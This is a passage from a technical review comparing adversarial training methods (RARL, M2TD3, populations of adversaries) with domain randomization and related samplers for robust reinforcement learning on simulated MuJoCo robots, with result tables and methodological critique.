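Vinitsky and colleagues trained the randomized policies on masses and frictions drawn from the validation ranges, so the validation set tested those policies on conditions they had trained on. The adversarial policies trained without changes to mass or friction, although the researchers used the validation scores to choose the settings for adversarial training. The held-out tests are fairer, because randomized training scaled all the frictions by one shared factor and so never paired a high-friction foot with a low-friction floor. The randomized policies still had an advantage, because their training range ended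 at exactly the values used in the tests.

The table gives the mean scores over ten seeds and the lowest of the eight held-out scores. Vinitsky and colleagues report the individual scores in an appendix but don't compare the methods by their lowest scores.

| Robot and measure | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation mean | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
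| Hopper, held-out mean | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Hopper, lowest held-out | 410 | 490 | 600 | 580 | 1,560 |
| HalfCheetah, validation mean | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out mean | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| HalfCheetah, lowest held-out | 4,400 | 5,110 | 4,960 | 5,560 | 2,800 |
| Ant, validation mean | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
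| Ant, held-out mean | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |
| Ant, lowest held-out | 130 | 420 | 210 | 160 | 700 |

### One adversary

Compared with plain PPO, a single adversary lowered the mean on the validation set by 7 per cent on Hopper and 1 per cent on HalfCheetah, and left it unchanged on Ant.

The single adversary did better on the held-out tests. Hopper's mean score nearly doubled because scores in five of the eight tests rose from a little over 400 to between 1,140 and 1,200. In the other three, scores fell from about 560 to about 500. Ant improved in all eight tests, with a mean gain of 10 per cent. HalfCheetah's mean hardly changed, but its scores became more consistent. In its hardest test, the standard deviation fell from 2,160 to 730.

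Domain randomization beat the single adversary in every held-out test on Hopper and Ant, but lost to it in every test on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah result is weak evidence for the adversary, which scored about the same there as plain PPO and won because randomization did unusually badly.

Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that a single adversary does not consistently make a policy more robust. This seems to contradict the RARL results of Pinto and colleagues, who used a force adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues used an action adversary, and they suggest that this may explain the difference. The base learner also changed from TRPO to PPO, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which change mattered.

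### Several adversaries

Populations of adversaries did better than a single adversary. Training against three adversaries raised the held-out mean on Hopper to 1,598, close to the 1,636 of domain randomization. Five adversaries gave the best HalfCheetah result of any method. On Ant, domain randomization had the highest score in all eight tests, and the better population scored 9 per cent less. Based on these results, Vinitsky and colleagues claim that a population provides robustness "comparable" to domain randomization.

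The claim is reasonable for mean scores but not for the worst case. On Hopper, the policies trained against three adversaries scored between 2,080 and 2,240 in five of the held-out tests and about 600 in the other three. The randomized policies scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight. The two means are nearly equal, but the lowest score with randomization is more than twice the lowest score with adversaries. An engineer who mainly wanted to avoid failures would choose the randomized policy, even though worst-case protection is the usual argument for an adversary.

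It isn't clear why Hopper's tests split in this way. Going by the published test descriptions, friction between the foot and the floor doesn't explain it. Two of the tests gave both the floor and the foot low friction, and the population scored 2,210 in one and 600 in the other.

On Ant, adding adversaries also did not improve the worst case. The lowest score was 420 with one adversary, 210 with three and 160 with five. All three are very low for a robot that can score above 5,000, so the differences may not mean much, but they are not evidence that a larger population finds the failures that matter.

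Vinitsky and colleagues also tried populations of up to eleven adversaries on Hopper. Held-out scores rose as the population grew to three, then generally declined. The researchers had expected such a limit because the adversaries split a fixed number of episodes, so each gets less training as more are added, but they did not test whether this caused the decline.

### How randomization failed on its own training range

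On HalfCheetah, domain randomization scored lower than plain PPO on the validation set, even though the randomized policy had trained on those conditions and the plain PPO policy had trained only at the default mass and friction. The randomized policy averaged 3,864 and the plain PPO policy averaged 5,659.

When Vinitsky and colleagues broke the scores down by mass and friction, they found that the randomized policy did much better on slippery surfaces than elsewhere. It had learned to favor low friction, and its average was far lower as a result. They first suggest that this comes from optimizing an average, which lets a policy give up performance in one part of the range to gain it in another.

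That can't be the whole explanation. A trade made to raise the mean shouldn't lower it, and the plain PPO policy shows that a much higher mean was possible. PPO must have failed to find a good solution, and Vinitsky and colleagues partly blame optimization difficulties. The average itself was poor, so this failure differs from one in which a high average hides very poor results in some cases.

To test whether the range had caused the earlier result, they repeated the HalfCheetah training with friction factors from 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9. Domain randomization was then the most robust method.

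The old range was an odd choice because its upper limit was below 1, so every training episode was more slippery than the default environment. A quarter of the draws had less than a third of the default friction. The new range is slightly wider, but it includes the default and leaves out the most slippery surfaces. Vinitsky and colleagues seem to have also scored every method over the new range. If so, the test changed along with the training, and the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained on the new range would handle the most slippery surfaces.

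They present this as a weakness of domain randomization that adversarial training avoids. A badly chosen friction range can't harm a method that never trains on one. The equivalent mistake for an adversary would be a badly chosen strength, but they tested only one strength, 0.25. So the experiment shows that careless randomization can be worse than none, but not that an adversary is less sensitive to its own settings.

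They also suggest EPOpt as a possible remedy, but it is not clear that it would have helped here. EPOpt replaces the average return with a harder objective, and PPO was already failing to optimize the average.

### Later tests of force adversaries

Researchers have since proposed many improvements to RARL, but few have compared them with domain randomization. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), for example, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues used 15 tasks to test an adversary that grows more skilled during training, but they compared it only with other adversarial methods and plain SAC.

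Two studies compare a single force adversary with domain randomization, on seven tasks in total. Randomization did better on six of them when the test changed mass or friction, though some of the margins were small.

In the first comparison, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained every method with PPO, using the same number of simulated steps and seven seeds. They tested the policies on 100 combinations of masses for two body parts, multiplying each mass by a factor from 0.1 to 1.9. They counted a combination as a success if fewer than 2 per cent of episodes ended before a set number of steps, so the count doesn't measure how fast the robot moved.

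| Training method | Inverted pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| Action adversary | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Force adversary (RARL) | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Domain randomization | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| Force adversary with stability constraint | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

The table is relevant to the disagreement between the two earlier studies. With the same base learner, the force adversary improved on plain PPO in all four tasks, while the action adversary reduced performance in three. This supports Vinitsky and colleagues' guess that the type of adversary matters. Zhai and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a disturbance at the motors may not correspond to any change in the robot's mass.

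As in the earlier comparison, the randomized policies trained on the test conditions, so their lead of under two points over RARL on HalfCheetah and Hopper is not impressive. On the double pendulum, a pole hinged on top of another pole, they scored lower than plain PPO. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to combinations that made the pendulum top-heavy and very hard to balance, which would have made training harder. This is the second case in which randomizing over a broad range did worse than not randomizing, even on the training conditions.

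The last row is Zhai and colleagues' own method. They observe that it is often easier to learn to topple an unstable robot than to learn to keep it upright, so a strong adversary can ruin training early on. They add a third network, $F$, that scores each state, and they penalize both the policy and the adversary when an update breaks the condition

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')]-F(s)\;\le\;\tfrac12\left(\lambda^2\|\omega\|-\|r\|\right)$$

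where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, $\omega$ is the disturbance, $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is a constant that the designer sets. For the policy, the penalty adds a push towards stability. For the adversary, it discourages updates that would make the system unstable.

The condition comes from the gain limit in H-infinity control but does not match it closely. Zhai and colleagues put the reward in place of a quantity that should stay small, whereas the policy tries to make the reward large. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theory does. The method clearly beat domain randomization on the double pendulum and Hopper, beat it by a smaller margin on HalfCheetah, and came within a point of it on the inverted pendulum. So an adversary can do better than randomization that trained on the test masses, though the ordinary RARL adversary did so on only one task.

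In the second study, *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Task Sequence* (2023), Li, Tian and colleagues returned to TRPO and tested policies on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d under a range of torso masses and friction values. In a separate test, they trained a new force adversary against each finished policy.

| Training method | Hopper, changed physics | HalfCheetah, changed physics | Walker2d, changed physics | Hopper, new adversary | HalfCheetah, new adversary | Walker2d, new adversary |
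|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TRPO | 1,789 | 4,768 | 2,609 | 568 | 4,541 | 2,121 |
| One force adversary (RARL) | 1,332 | 3,877 | 2,808 | 603 | 4,249 | 2,702 |
| Three adversaries | 1,516 | 4,398 | 2,492 | 904 | 4,499 | 2,733 |
| Domain randomization | 1,681 | 4,579 | 2,995 | 310 | 4,283 | 2,826 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 2,190 | 5,061 | 3,414 | 1,503 | 4,889 | 3,550 |

When the physics changed, domain randomization beat RARL by 26 per cent on Hopper, 18 per cent on HalfCheetah and 7 per cent on Walker2d. It also beat the population of three adversaries on every robot. Against a new adversary, RARL scored almost twice as much as randomization on Hopper but had no such advantage on HalfCheetah or Walker2d, so training against one adversary seems to help against another only on some robots.

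These numbers deserve less weight than the earlier ones. Plain TRPO beat both RARL and domain randomization under changed physics on Hopper and HalfCheetah, which conflicts with the original RARL results for the same robots and base learner. Either the two robustness methods had poor settings or the tests were too mild to require them. The randomization baseline also may not be ordinary uniform sampling. Li and colleagues describe it only as training under random perturbations, and the source they cite for it is a paper on active domain randomization, in which a learned sampler picks the parameters.

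Their own method scored highest in all six columns, and it is closer in aim to domain randomization than to RARL. It maximizes the average return over a set of training tasks, but controls which tasks the policy sees. A genetic algorithm creates new tasks from the more useful old ones, searching for tasks on which the policy has just improved. It then discards any whose return is far above or below the policy's current average. The tasks get harder as the policy improves. In their Walker2d example, the tasks are pushes of different sizes and directions.

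Some of the method's lead may come from extra information given to its policy. Li and colleagues also gave the policy the previous state and action, which it could use to infer hidden quantities such as friction. In a car-racing game, the method scored lower without this extra input. If the baselines saw only the current state, as in their standard form, they lacked this small memory.

### Four-legged robots

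Two studies of four-legged robots address the question less directly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) describes a method that trains in a single nominal simulator and adds a pessimistic allowance for errors in the physics to the learning objective. The method learns which errors to allow for, but no second agent pushes the robot. The paper compared it with domain randomization on the A1, a commercial quadruped, using standing and walking tasks meant for transfer to the real robot. Domain randomization learned more slowly, because one policy had to work in very different simulators, but it did better at walking. The paper attributes this to walking being more sensitive than standing to errors in the simulator. It suggests combining the two methods so that randomization could use narrower ranges.

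*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) uses a learned adversary to look for weaknesses in finished controllers. A quadruped policy trained with domain randomization withstood larger pushes than one trained without it, but the adversary could still make it fall. Randomization had therefore left weaknesses, though this doesn't show that adversarial training would have left fewer, since an attacker trained against one fixed policy has an advantage however that policy was trained. The researchers use attacks to supplement randomization, fine-tuning existing controllers against them. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, one such controller quickly lost its balance before fine-tuning and recovered better afterwards.

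## Does an adversary that sets physical parameters beat uniform sampling of the same parameters?

In most of the locomotion studies, only the randomized policy was trained on the test conditions. Comparing domain randomization with a parameter adversary avoids this imbalance, because both methods vary the same parameters over the same ranges, and the tests can cover those ranges.

Domain randomization here maximizes the average return over uniform draws from Ω, the set of allowed parameter values. Training against a parameter adversary maximizes the lowest return in that set instead:

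$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\xi\in\Omega}J(\pi,\xi)$$

If training solved both problems exactly, the randomized policy's mean score would be at least as high as the adversarial policy's, and the adversarial policy's worst-case score would be at least as high as the randomized policy's. Experiments do produce exceptions, which must come from incomplete training or noisy scores.

### How M2TD3 searches for bad parameters

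Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) added a parameter adversary to TD3 in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* and called the result M2TD3. They assume that the real robot's parameters lie in Ω and stay fixed during an episode. This assumption fits factory robots that differ slightly from one another, or a robot that wears out slowly.

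M2TD3's critic takes the physical parameters as input along with the state $s$ and the action $a$, so its estimate of the return is $Q(s,a,\xi)$. It trains towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'),\xi)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and ξ holds the values that the simulator used on that step. Changing the friction value in the input then gives a prediction of how the return would change, without another run of the simulator. The control policy itself still receives only the state.

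The method keeps five candidates for the worst parameters and trains as follows:

1. Draw ξ at the start of an episode, run the episode, and store every step together with ξ.
2. At each step, update the critic on 100 stored steps.
3. At every second step, average the critic's predicted return over a batch of stored states, once for each candidate. Pick the candidate with the lowest average.
4. Adjust the policy slightly to raise that prediction. At the same time, adjust the candidate slightly to lower it.
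5. Replace any candidate that lies very close to another one, or that seldom has the lowest prediction, with a fresh uniform draw.

So M2TD3 has no adversary network. Its adversary is five sets of numbers that move around inside Ω.

The draws in step 1 are uniform for the first 100,000 training steps. After that they cluster around the candidates, especially those that often have the lowest prediction, and the clusters tighten until halfway through training. The early spread matters because the critic can't be used to identify low friction as the problem until it has learned something about low friction.

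Step 4 also differs from RARL, which trains the two sides in turns. Tanabe and colleagues use a game to show that taking turns can diverge. One player picks $x$ to raise $y^2-x^2+cxy$, and the other picks $y$ to lower it. Both players should end up at zero. With $c=4$, the best reply to any $y$ is $x=2y$, and the best reply to any $x$ is $y=-2x$. Starting from $y=1$, the players choose $x=2$, $y=-4$, $x=-8$, $y=16$, and the values keep growing without limit. If both players instead take small steps at the same time, they spiral in to zero. RARL doesn't train either side all the way to a best reply in each turn, so it needn't diverge like this, but each side still has to learn against an opponent that keeps changing.

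The five candidates are meant to keep the policy from learning to cancel a single adversary. In one HalfCheetah task, the worst friction value switched between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. A single candidate could settle near one of these while the policy got worse at the others. On a pendulum with variable pole mass, the worst-case score was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

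### M2TD3 against uniform sampling

Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from six MuJoCo robots. The number in each task's name in the table shows how many parameters vary, and these are all masses or friction. The two "small" tasks use narrower friction ranges. The researchers trained the domain randomization policies with TD3, drawing the parameters uniformly for each episode. For every method, they trained ten policies per task for two to five million steps.

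The test used ten evenly spaced values of each parameter, so three parameters gave 1,000 combinations. Each policy ran for 30 episodes per combination. A policy's worst-case return is its lowest 30-episode average for any combination, and its mean return is the average over all combinations. "Soft" is a variant of M2TD3, and DR is domain randomization.

| Task | Worst: M2TD3 | Worst: soft | Worst: DR | Mean: M2TD3 | Mean: soft | Mean: DR |
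|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 3,840 | 4,080 | 3,510 | 4,510 | 4,780 | 5,250 |
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 3,920 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 5,560 | 6,320 |
| Ant 3 | 100 | 70 | −320 | 2,660 | 2,980 | 3,620 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 3,140 | 3,240 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 4,000 | 5,930 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2,610 | 2,820 | 2,120 | 4,350 | 4,520 | 5,790 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 930 | 1,530 | 1,090 | 3,790 | 4,020 | 5,540 |
| Hopper 1 | 621 | 598 | 528 | 2,680 | 2,670 | 2,570 |
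| Hopper 2 | 533 | 579 | 468 | 2,510 | 2,260 | 1,890 |
| Hopper 3 | 284 | 198 | 210 | 850 | 790 | 1,500 |
| HumanoidStandup 1 | 93,300 | 94,900 | 96,800 | 108,000 | 103,000 | 112,000 |
| HumanoidStandup 2 | 65,000 | 79,400 | 73,100 | 97,000 | 107,000 | 106,000 |
| HumanoidStandup 3 | 62,000 | 59,900 | 54,100 | 109,000 | 104,000 | 104,000 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 822 | 653 | 318 | 966 | 917 | 932 |
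| InvertedPendulum 2 | 356 | 136 | 57 | 613 | 626 | 918 |
| Walker 1 | 2,830 | 3,020 | 2,190 | 3,700 | 3,510 | 3,590 |
| Walker 2 | 3,140 | 2,640 | 2,310 | 4,720 | 4,370 | 4,540 |
| Walker 3 | 1,940 | 2,000 | 1,320 | 4,270 | 4,210 | 4,480 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 5,070 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 6,040 | 8,110 |
| Small Hopper 1 | 2,880 | 2,230 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 2,440 | 3,440 |

M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return on 13 tasks, and domain randomization had the higher mean return on 13. About half of the differences across the two measures are within two standard errors, so they could be due to variation between training runs. Among the larger differences, M2TD3 leads on seven tasks for the worst case and randomization on one. For the mean, randomization leads on nine and M2TD3 on one. This pattern is expected, because M2TD3 optimizes worst-case return and domain randomization optimizes mean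 return.

On InvertedPendulum 2, policies trained with domain randomization averaged 918 out of a possible 1,000 but scored only 57 at the worst combination of pole mass and cart mass. M2TD3 raised the worst score to 356 but had a lower mean, 613.

On InvertedPendulum 1, where only the pole mass varies, M2TD3 raised the worst score from 318 to 822 without lowering the mean. The randomized policies failed with light poles. Pole mass ranged from 1 to 31, so a uniform draw fell below 4 in only a tenth of episodes. A log-uniform draw, which Peng and colleagues used for mass, would fall below 4 in about 40 per cent. Tanabe and colleagues tested only uniform draws, so a different distribution might have closed part of this gap without an adversary.

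Randomization had better worst-case performance on HalfCheetah 1 and 3, HumanoidStandup 1 and 2, and both small tasks, but only the Small HalfCheetah difference was larger than the noise. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that worst-case training is less stable, so it can stop at a policy that is mediocre everywhere. When the range is narrow and returns vary little across it, a good average already implies a good worst case, so randomization does better because its objective is easier to optimize.

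The width of the parameter range could also matter more than the choice of method. On HalfCheetah, with a top friction value of 4.0, randomization had a worst-case return of 3,190 and M2TD3 had 3,140, a difference of only 50 points. Lowering the top value to 3.0 raised randomization's worst-case return to 6,760 and M2TD3's to 5,270.

### The softer variant

SoftM2TD3 trains the policy on all five candidates at once instead of only the worst one. Its policy objective is

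$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k\,\bar Q(\hat\xi_k)$$

where $\bar Q(\hat\xi_k)$ is the critic's average prediction for candidate $k$. The weight $w_k$ is a running estimate of how often that candidate has had the lowest prediction. With equal weights, the policy trains on an average over five parameter settings, much as in domain randomization. With all the weight on one candidate, the objective is that of M2TD3.

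Tanabe and colleagues hoped that this easier objective would improve the mean and help on tasks where plain M2TD3 lost to randomization, but its mean was higher than M2TD3's on only nine of the 19 tasks. It beat randomization in the worst case on 15 tasks, two more than M2TD3 did, but did worse than M2TD3 on both small tasks, where the problem was most obvious.

### What else differed between the methods

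In the adapted version of RARL, the adversary chose parameters without receiving the robot's state, and the adversary and the policy took turns training with DDPG. Domain randomization beat it on 18 of 19 tasks in the worst case and on all 19 in the mean. But RARL's policies had barely learned to move. On HalfCheetah 1 they averaged −460, whereas plain TD3 policies trained only at the default friction averaged 2,790. A version of RARL on TRPO also scored poorly. These runs show that this adversary failed, but they are weak evidence about parameter adversaries in general.

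Tanabe and colleagues also ran their method on DDPG, where it beat RARL with the same base learner on all 19 tasks, in both the worst case and the mean. The way the adversary trains therefore matters a great deal. But replacing TD3 with DDPG was enough to erase their method's lead over randomization on TD3, leaving it with a lower worst-case return in 12 of the 19 tasks.

M3DDPG, whose learning rule assumes that the adversary can choose new parameters at every step, had worse worst-case performance than the DDPG version of M2TD3 on 17 tasks. The test parameters stayed fixed within each episode, so M3DDPG trained the policy for a stronger adversary than the tests included.

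In the main comparison, M2TD3's critic received the physical parameters, but the critic used with randomization did not. The same action in the same state leads to different returns at different frictions, and a critic without the friction value can only learn their average. Giving the randomized policy's critic the same input would show how much of M2TD3's lead comes from the adversary, but the experiments don't include that test.

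### Training on the worst random draws

EPOpt lies between uniform sampling and a parameter adversary. In each iteration, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, drew 240 sets of parameters and ran one episode with each. They then passed only the lowest-scoring fraction ε to TRPO. At ε = 0.1, the policy learns from 24 episodes and ignores the other 216. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\;\middle|\;J(\pi,\xi)\le q_\epsilon(\pi)\right]$$

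where $q_\epsilon(\pi)$ is the return that a fraction ε of the draws fall below. At ε = 1 this is domain randomization, and as ε shrinks it approaches the worst case.

Starting with a small ε made learning unstable. Updates on bad episodes mostly teach the policy what to avoid, and early in training it also needs examples of success. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used ε = 1 for the first 100 iterations and the chosen value for the next 100.

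The policies were tested on Hopper over a grid of parameter values. Training varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, except for the policy in the first row of the table, which trained only at the average parameter values. The 10th percentile is the score that a tenth of the test results fall below.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
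| Fixed parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All draws (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst 20 per cent | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst 10 per cent | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst 5 per cent | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Plain randomization nearly doubled the mean. Training on the worst 10 per cent of episodes then lowered that mean by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst half scored lower on all four measures than training on every episode.

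The training parameters were sampled from bell curves centred on their average values and cut off at fixed limits. Extreme values were therefore rarer in training than on the evenly spaced test grid, and selecting the worst episodes may have partly compensated for this. Uniform sampling would have been a stronger baseline.

EPOpt can't search for failures. It can only select from the episodes it has sampled, so it misses a bad combination of parameters that no draw produces, whereas M2TD3's candidates can follow the critic's predictions into a region that has rarely been simulated. But EPOpt ranks episodes by the returns the policy actually obtained, so a critic's errors can't affect which ones it selects. It can still mistake an unlucky start for difficult parameters, because it runs one episode per draw, and that episode may score low merely because of its starting position.

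Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy with torso mass fixed and the other three parameters random, then varied the torso mass in testing. With ε = 0.1, the policy worked across a broad range of masses, though less well than one trained on varied masses. They compared the policy with one trained on fixed parameters, so the result doesn't show whether plain randomization of the other three would have worked as well.

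### Looking for changed behaviour instead of low return

A learned sampler can be trained for a goal other than low return. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) rewarded its sampler for finding parameters under which the control policy behaves differently than it does at the default values.

For each proposed set of parameters, the control policy runs one episode with those parameters and one in the nominal environment. A third network, the discriminator, takes individual transitions from these runs (a state, an action and the next state) and learns to estimate the probability $D$ that a transition came from the randomized simulator. The sampler's reward is the average of $\log D$, which is close to zero when the run is easy to recognize as randomized and strongly negative when it resembles a nominal run. The control policy trains only on the randomized runs, using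 the ordinary task reward.

The sampler is a set of 10 or 15 small networks that move through the parameter space in small steps. Their update rule pushes them apart so that they don't all propose the same conditions. As the policy masters one region, its behaviour there becomes harder to tell from its default behaviour, so the sampler's reward drops and it moves to another region.

This differs from a zero-sum game because the sampler isn't directly rewarded for the policy's failures. Seeking different behavior often has the same result as seeking failures, since a policy that falls over also behaves differently. The results differ when the policy does well in an unusual way. For example, a heavier robot might need a different gait to earn the same return. The sampler would keep proposing that robot, but a return-minimizing adversary would not be rewarded for doing so.

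Mehta and colleagues compared the method with uniform sampling, using DDPG for both. They report the results as plots, without score tables:

- In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they varied the strength of the main engine between 8 and 20. Uniform sampling failed to solve the task with weak engines. The learned sampler came close to a policy trained only on the hard range from 8 to 11, which the researchers had picked by hand.
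- In a puck-pushing task, they trained on puck friction and damping between 0.67 and 1 times the default and tested at 0.5 to 0.67 times, where the puck slides further. The learned sampler did better in all but one test region.
- In a reaching task with eight random joint parameters, the test used lower values than any in training. Uniform sampling produced less consistent policies and lower scores.

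Five policies per method then ran on real robot arms without further training, with 125 trials per method in each test condition. The policies from the learned sampler did as well or better overall, and their results varied less.

Active domain randomization used more simulation than uniform sampling. Each method got one million steps in randomized simulators, but active domain randomization also needed runs in the default simulator for its discriminator. If those runs were about as long, it used roughly twice as much simulation in total. Giving uniform sampling twice the steps would have made the comparison fairer. The extra steps might not have helped, though, because on the puck task the policies trained with uniform sampling got worse as training went on.

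A learned sampler can also concentrate on conditions that make the task nearly impossible. When Mehta and colleagues first let engine strength vary between 6 and 20, the sampler mostly chose values below about 8, where landing is almost impossible, and the policies failed. Uniform sampling would have spent only about 14 per cent of its episodes there. The researchers count this as an advantage, because a plot of the sampler's choices showed which part of the range to remove before any test on a real robot. However, including such conditions in the range can do more harm with a learned sampler than with a uniform one.

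They argue that their sampler is easier to reuse than a trained RARL adversary, because the adversary would overpower a policy that is just starting to learn. A new LunarLander policy trained with an already trained sampler handled weak engines even better than the first policy, though it learned more slowly at the default engine strength. They did not run RARL themselves.

### An adversary that exists only in the learning rule

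*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* trains only in the nominal environment and replaces the learned opponent with a penalty in the value estimate.

After each simulated step, the method calculates how much the value of the next state would change if the predicted state were slightly wrong. It allows larger errors in the directions that change the value more, and subtracts a matching penalty from the value estimate. In the paper's example, a particle moves towards a target, and horizontal errors affect its value more than vertical ones, in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6. The adversarial set is an ellipse that allows errors of up to 0.8 horizontally and 0.6 vertically, whereas a fixed circular set would allow equal errors in both directions.

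In the SAC version, these errors are in the predicted next state, not in mass or friction. The comparison with domain randomization on the A1 quadruped is therefore less direct than the M2TD3 tests, where both methods vary the same quantities. Randomization sampled body mass from 10 to 14 kilograms, motor strength and motor friction from 0.8 to 1.2 times their defaults, and sensor delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds. The paper gives the same ranges for the real robot, so the designer chose the parameters and ranges well. The policy with the penalty was trained with a body mass of 12 kilograms and no sensor delay.

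Each policy then ran 50 episodes on the real robot. Randomization had an advantage in walking but not in standing, where the penalty was enough to replace it. A walking policy trained with neither method hardly moved the robot's legs. With the penalty, the robot bent and moved all four legs and walked faster, but it performed much worse than in simulation. The robot receives 33 commands per second, so a 40-millisecond delay lasts longer than one control step, and a policy trained without delay may handle it poorly. The paper doesn't separate the effect of delay from that of the other parameters.

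### What a better worst case costs

In both M2TD3 and EPOpt, training more on bad parameters usually raises the lowest scores and lowers the mean, but the tradeoff varies a great deal. On Ant 2, M2TD3's mean was 14 per cent lower than randomization's, and its worst case was two and a half times as high. On HalfCheetah 1, its mean was 34 per cent lower and its worst case was no better.

Sometimes a learned sampler improves performance on difficult settings without reducing it on easy ones. In LunarLander, every method could land with engine strengths above 12, and the policy trained with the learned sampler could also land with weaker engines. The result was similar for the pendulum with a variable pole mass. In both tasks, one policy could handle nearly the whole range, but uniform sampling had trained it too little on the difficult settings.

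## What do benchmarks that run both methods under one protocol find?

Most comparisons so far come from researchers who were introducing their own method and also chose the tasks, the test ranges and the competing methods' settings. A benchmark sets the tasks and tests in advance and uses them for every method. Of three recent benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning, two run both RARL and domain randomization.

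### RRLS: one base learner for every method

*RRLS* (Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) assembled six MuJoCo tasks and used five of them to compare plain TD3 with four robust methods: domain randomization, an action adversary, RARL, and M2TD3, the parameter adversary that uses its critic to search for bad masses and frictions. All five methods used TD3, with ten policies per task and five million training steps, so the choice of base learner can't explain the differences.

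The action adversary follows a scheme called NR-MDP. The robot executes a weighted average of two commands,

$$\alpha\,a+(1-\alpha)\,\bar a$$

where $a$ comes from the policy and $\bar a$ from the adversary. The adversary therefore replaces part of the policy's command instead of adding to it.

Each task varies three masses or frictions at once, over very wide ranges based on those of Tanabe and colleagues. Ant's front left leg has a default mass of 0.04 but is tested at up to 3.0, 75 times as heavy. Hopper's torso has a default mass of 3.53, which is outside the test range of 0.1 to 3.0. Domain randomization drew its training parameters uniformly from the same ranges.

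The table gives the worst and mean raw scores over an evenly spaced grid of parameter values.

| Task and measure | Plain TD3 | Domain randomization | RARL | Action adversary | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, worst | −124 | 20 | 960 | −745 | 2,323 |
| Ant, mean | 2,600 | 7,501 | 4,651 | 4,198 | 5,577 |
| HalfCheetah, worst | −546 | 2,211 | −212 | −819 | 2,032 |
| HalfCheetah, mean | 2,351 | 6,170 | 207 | 1,389 | 4,001 |
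| Hopper, worst | 69 | 245 | 170 | 6 | 274 |
| Hopper, mean | 733 | 1,688 | 276 | 340 | 1,193 |
| HumanoidStandup, worst | 64,577 | 64,887 | 67,822 | 48,318 | 71,901 |
| HumanoidStandup, mean | 100,533 | 110,940 | 104,765 | 92,972 | 109,598 |
| Walker, worst | 114 | 1,318 | 360 | 16 | 2,214 |
| Walker, mean | 2,965 | 4,611 | 2,493 | 1,501 | 4,311 |

Domain randomization had the highest mean on all five tasks. In the worst case, it beat RARL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker and lost on Ant and HumanoidStandup. The gaps on HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant are more than three standard errors wide, but the other two could be noise. Zouitine and colleagues write in their discussion that RARL had the better worst case on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but their raw and normalized tables both show the opposite.

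Ant is the only task where RARL had a clearly better worst-case score than domain randomization. The randomized policies averaged 7,501 there but scored about zero at the worst combination of masses. RARL raised that worst score to 960 and M2TD3 raised it to 2,323, but their mean scores were 38 and 26 per cent lower, respectively, than that of the randomized policies.

On HalfCheetah, RARL did far worse than training with no disturbance. Its policies averaged 207 across the grid and scored −74 against the adversary they had trained with, so they had hardly learned to run. Virji, Alhosh and Lo, who also added RARL to TD3, reported 5,122 on the same robot in the nominal environment. The tests differ, but a gap that large suggests the two adversaries differed greatly in strength or design.

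Zouitine and colleagues don't make clear which kind of adversary their RARL runs used. The suite includes force ranges modelled on the original RARL experiments, with up to 3 units of force in each direction on chosen body parts. However, they describe the experiment as using the mass and friction ranges, and the suite's adversary module can change those parameters at every step. Either kind of adversary would have put RARL at a disadvantage. With a force adversary, RARL would never have trained on the tested masses and frictions, while domain randomization did. An adversary that reset friction anywhere between 0.1 and 4.0 at every step would have been much harsher than the tests, which kept each value fixed for the whole episode. On Walker, RARL's training curve also levelled off only near the end of the five million steps, so a longer run might have helped.

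Policies trained against the action adversary had the lowest worst-case score on every task. A separate test shows that they had learned to handle that adversary very well.

| Task | Score against its own adversary | Mean score under changed masses and frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,580 | 4,198 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,990 | 1,389 |
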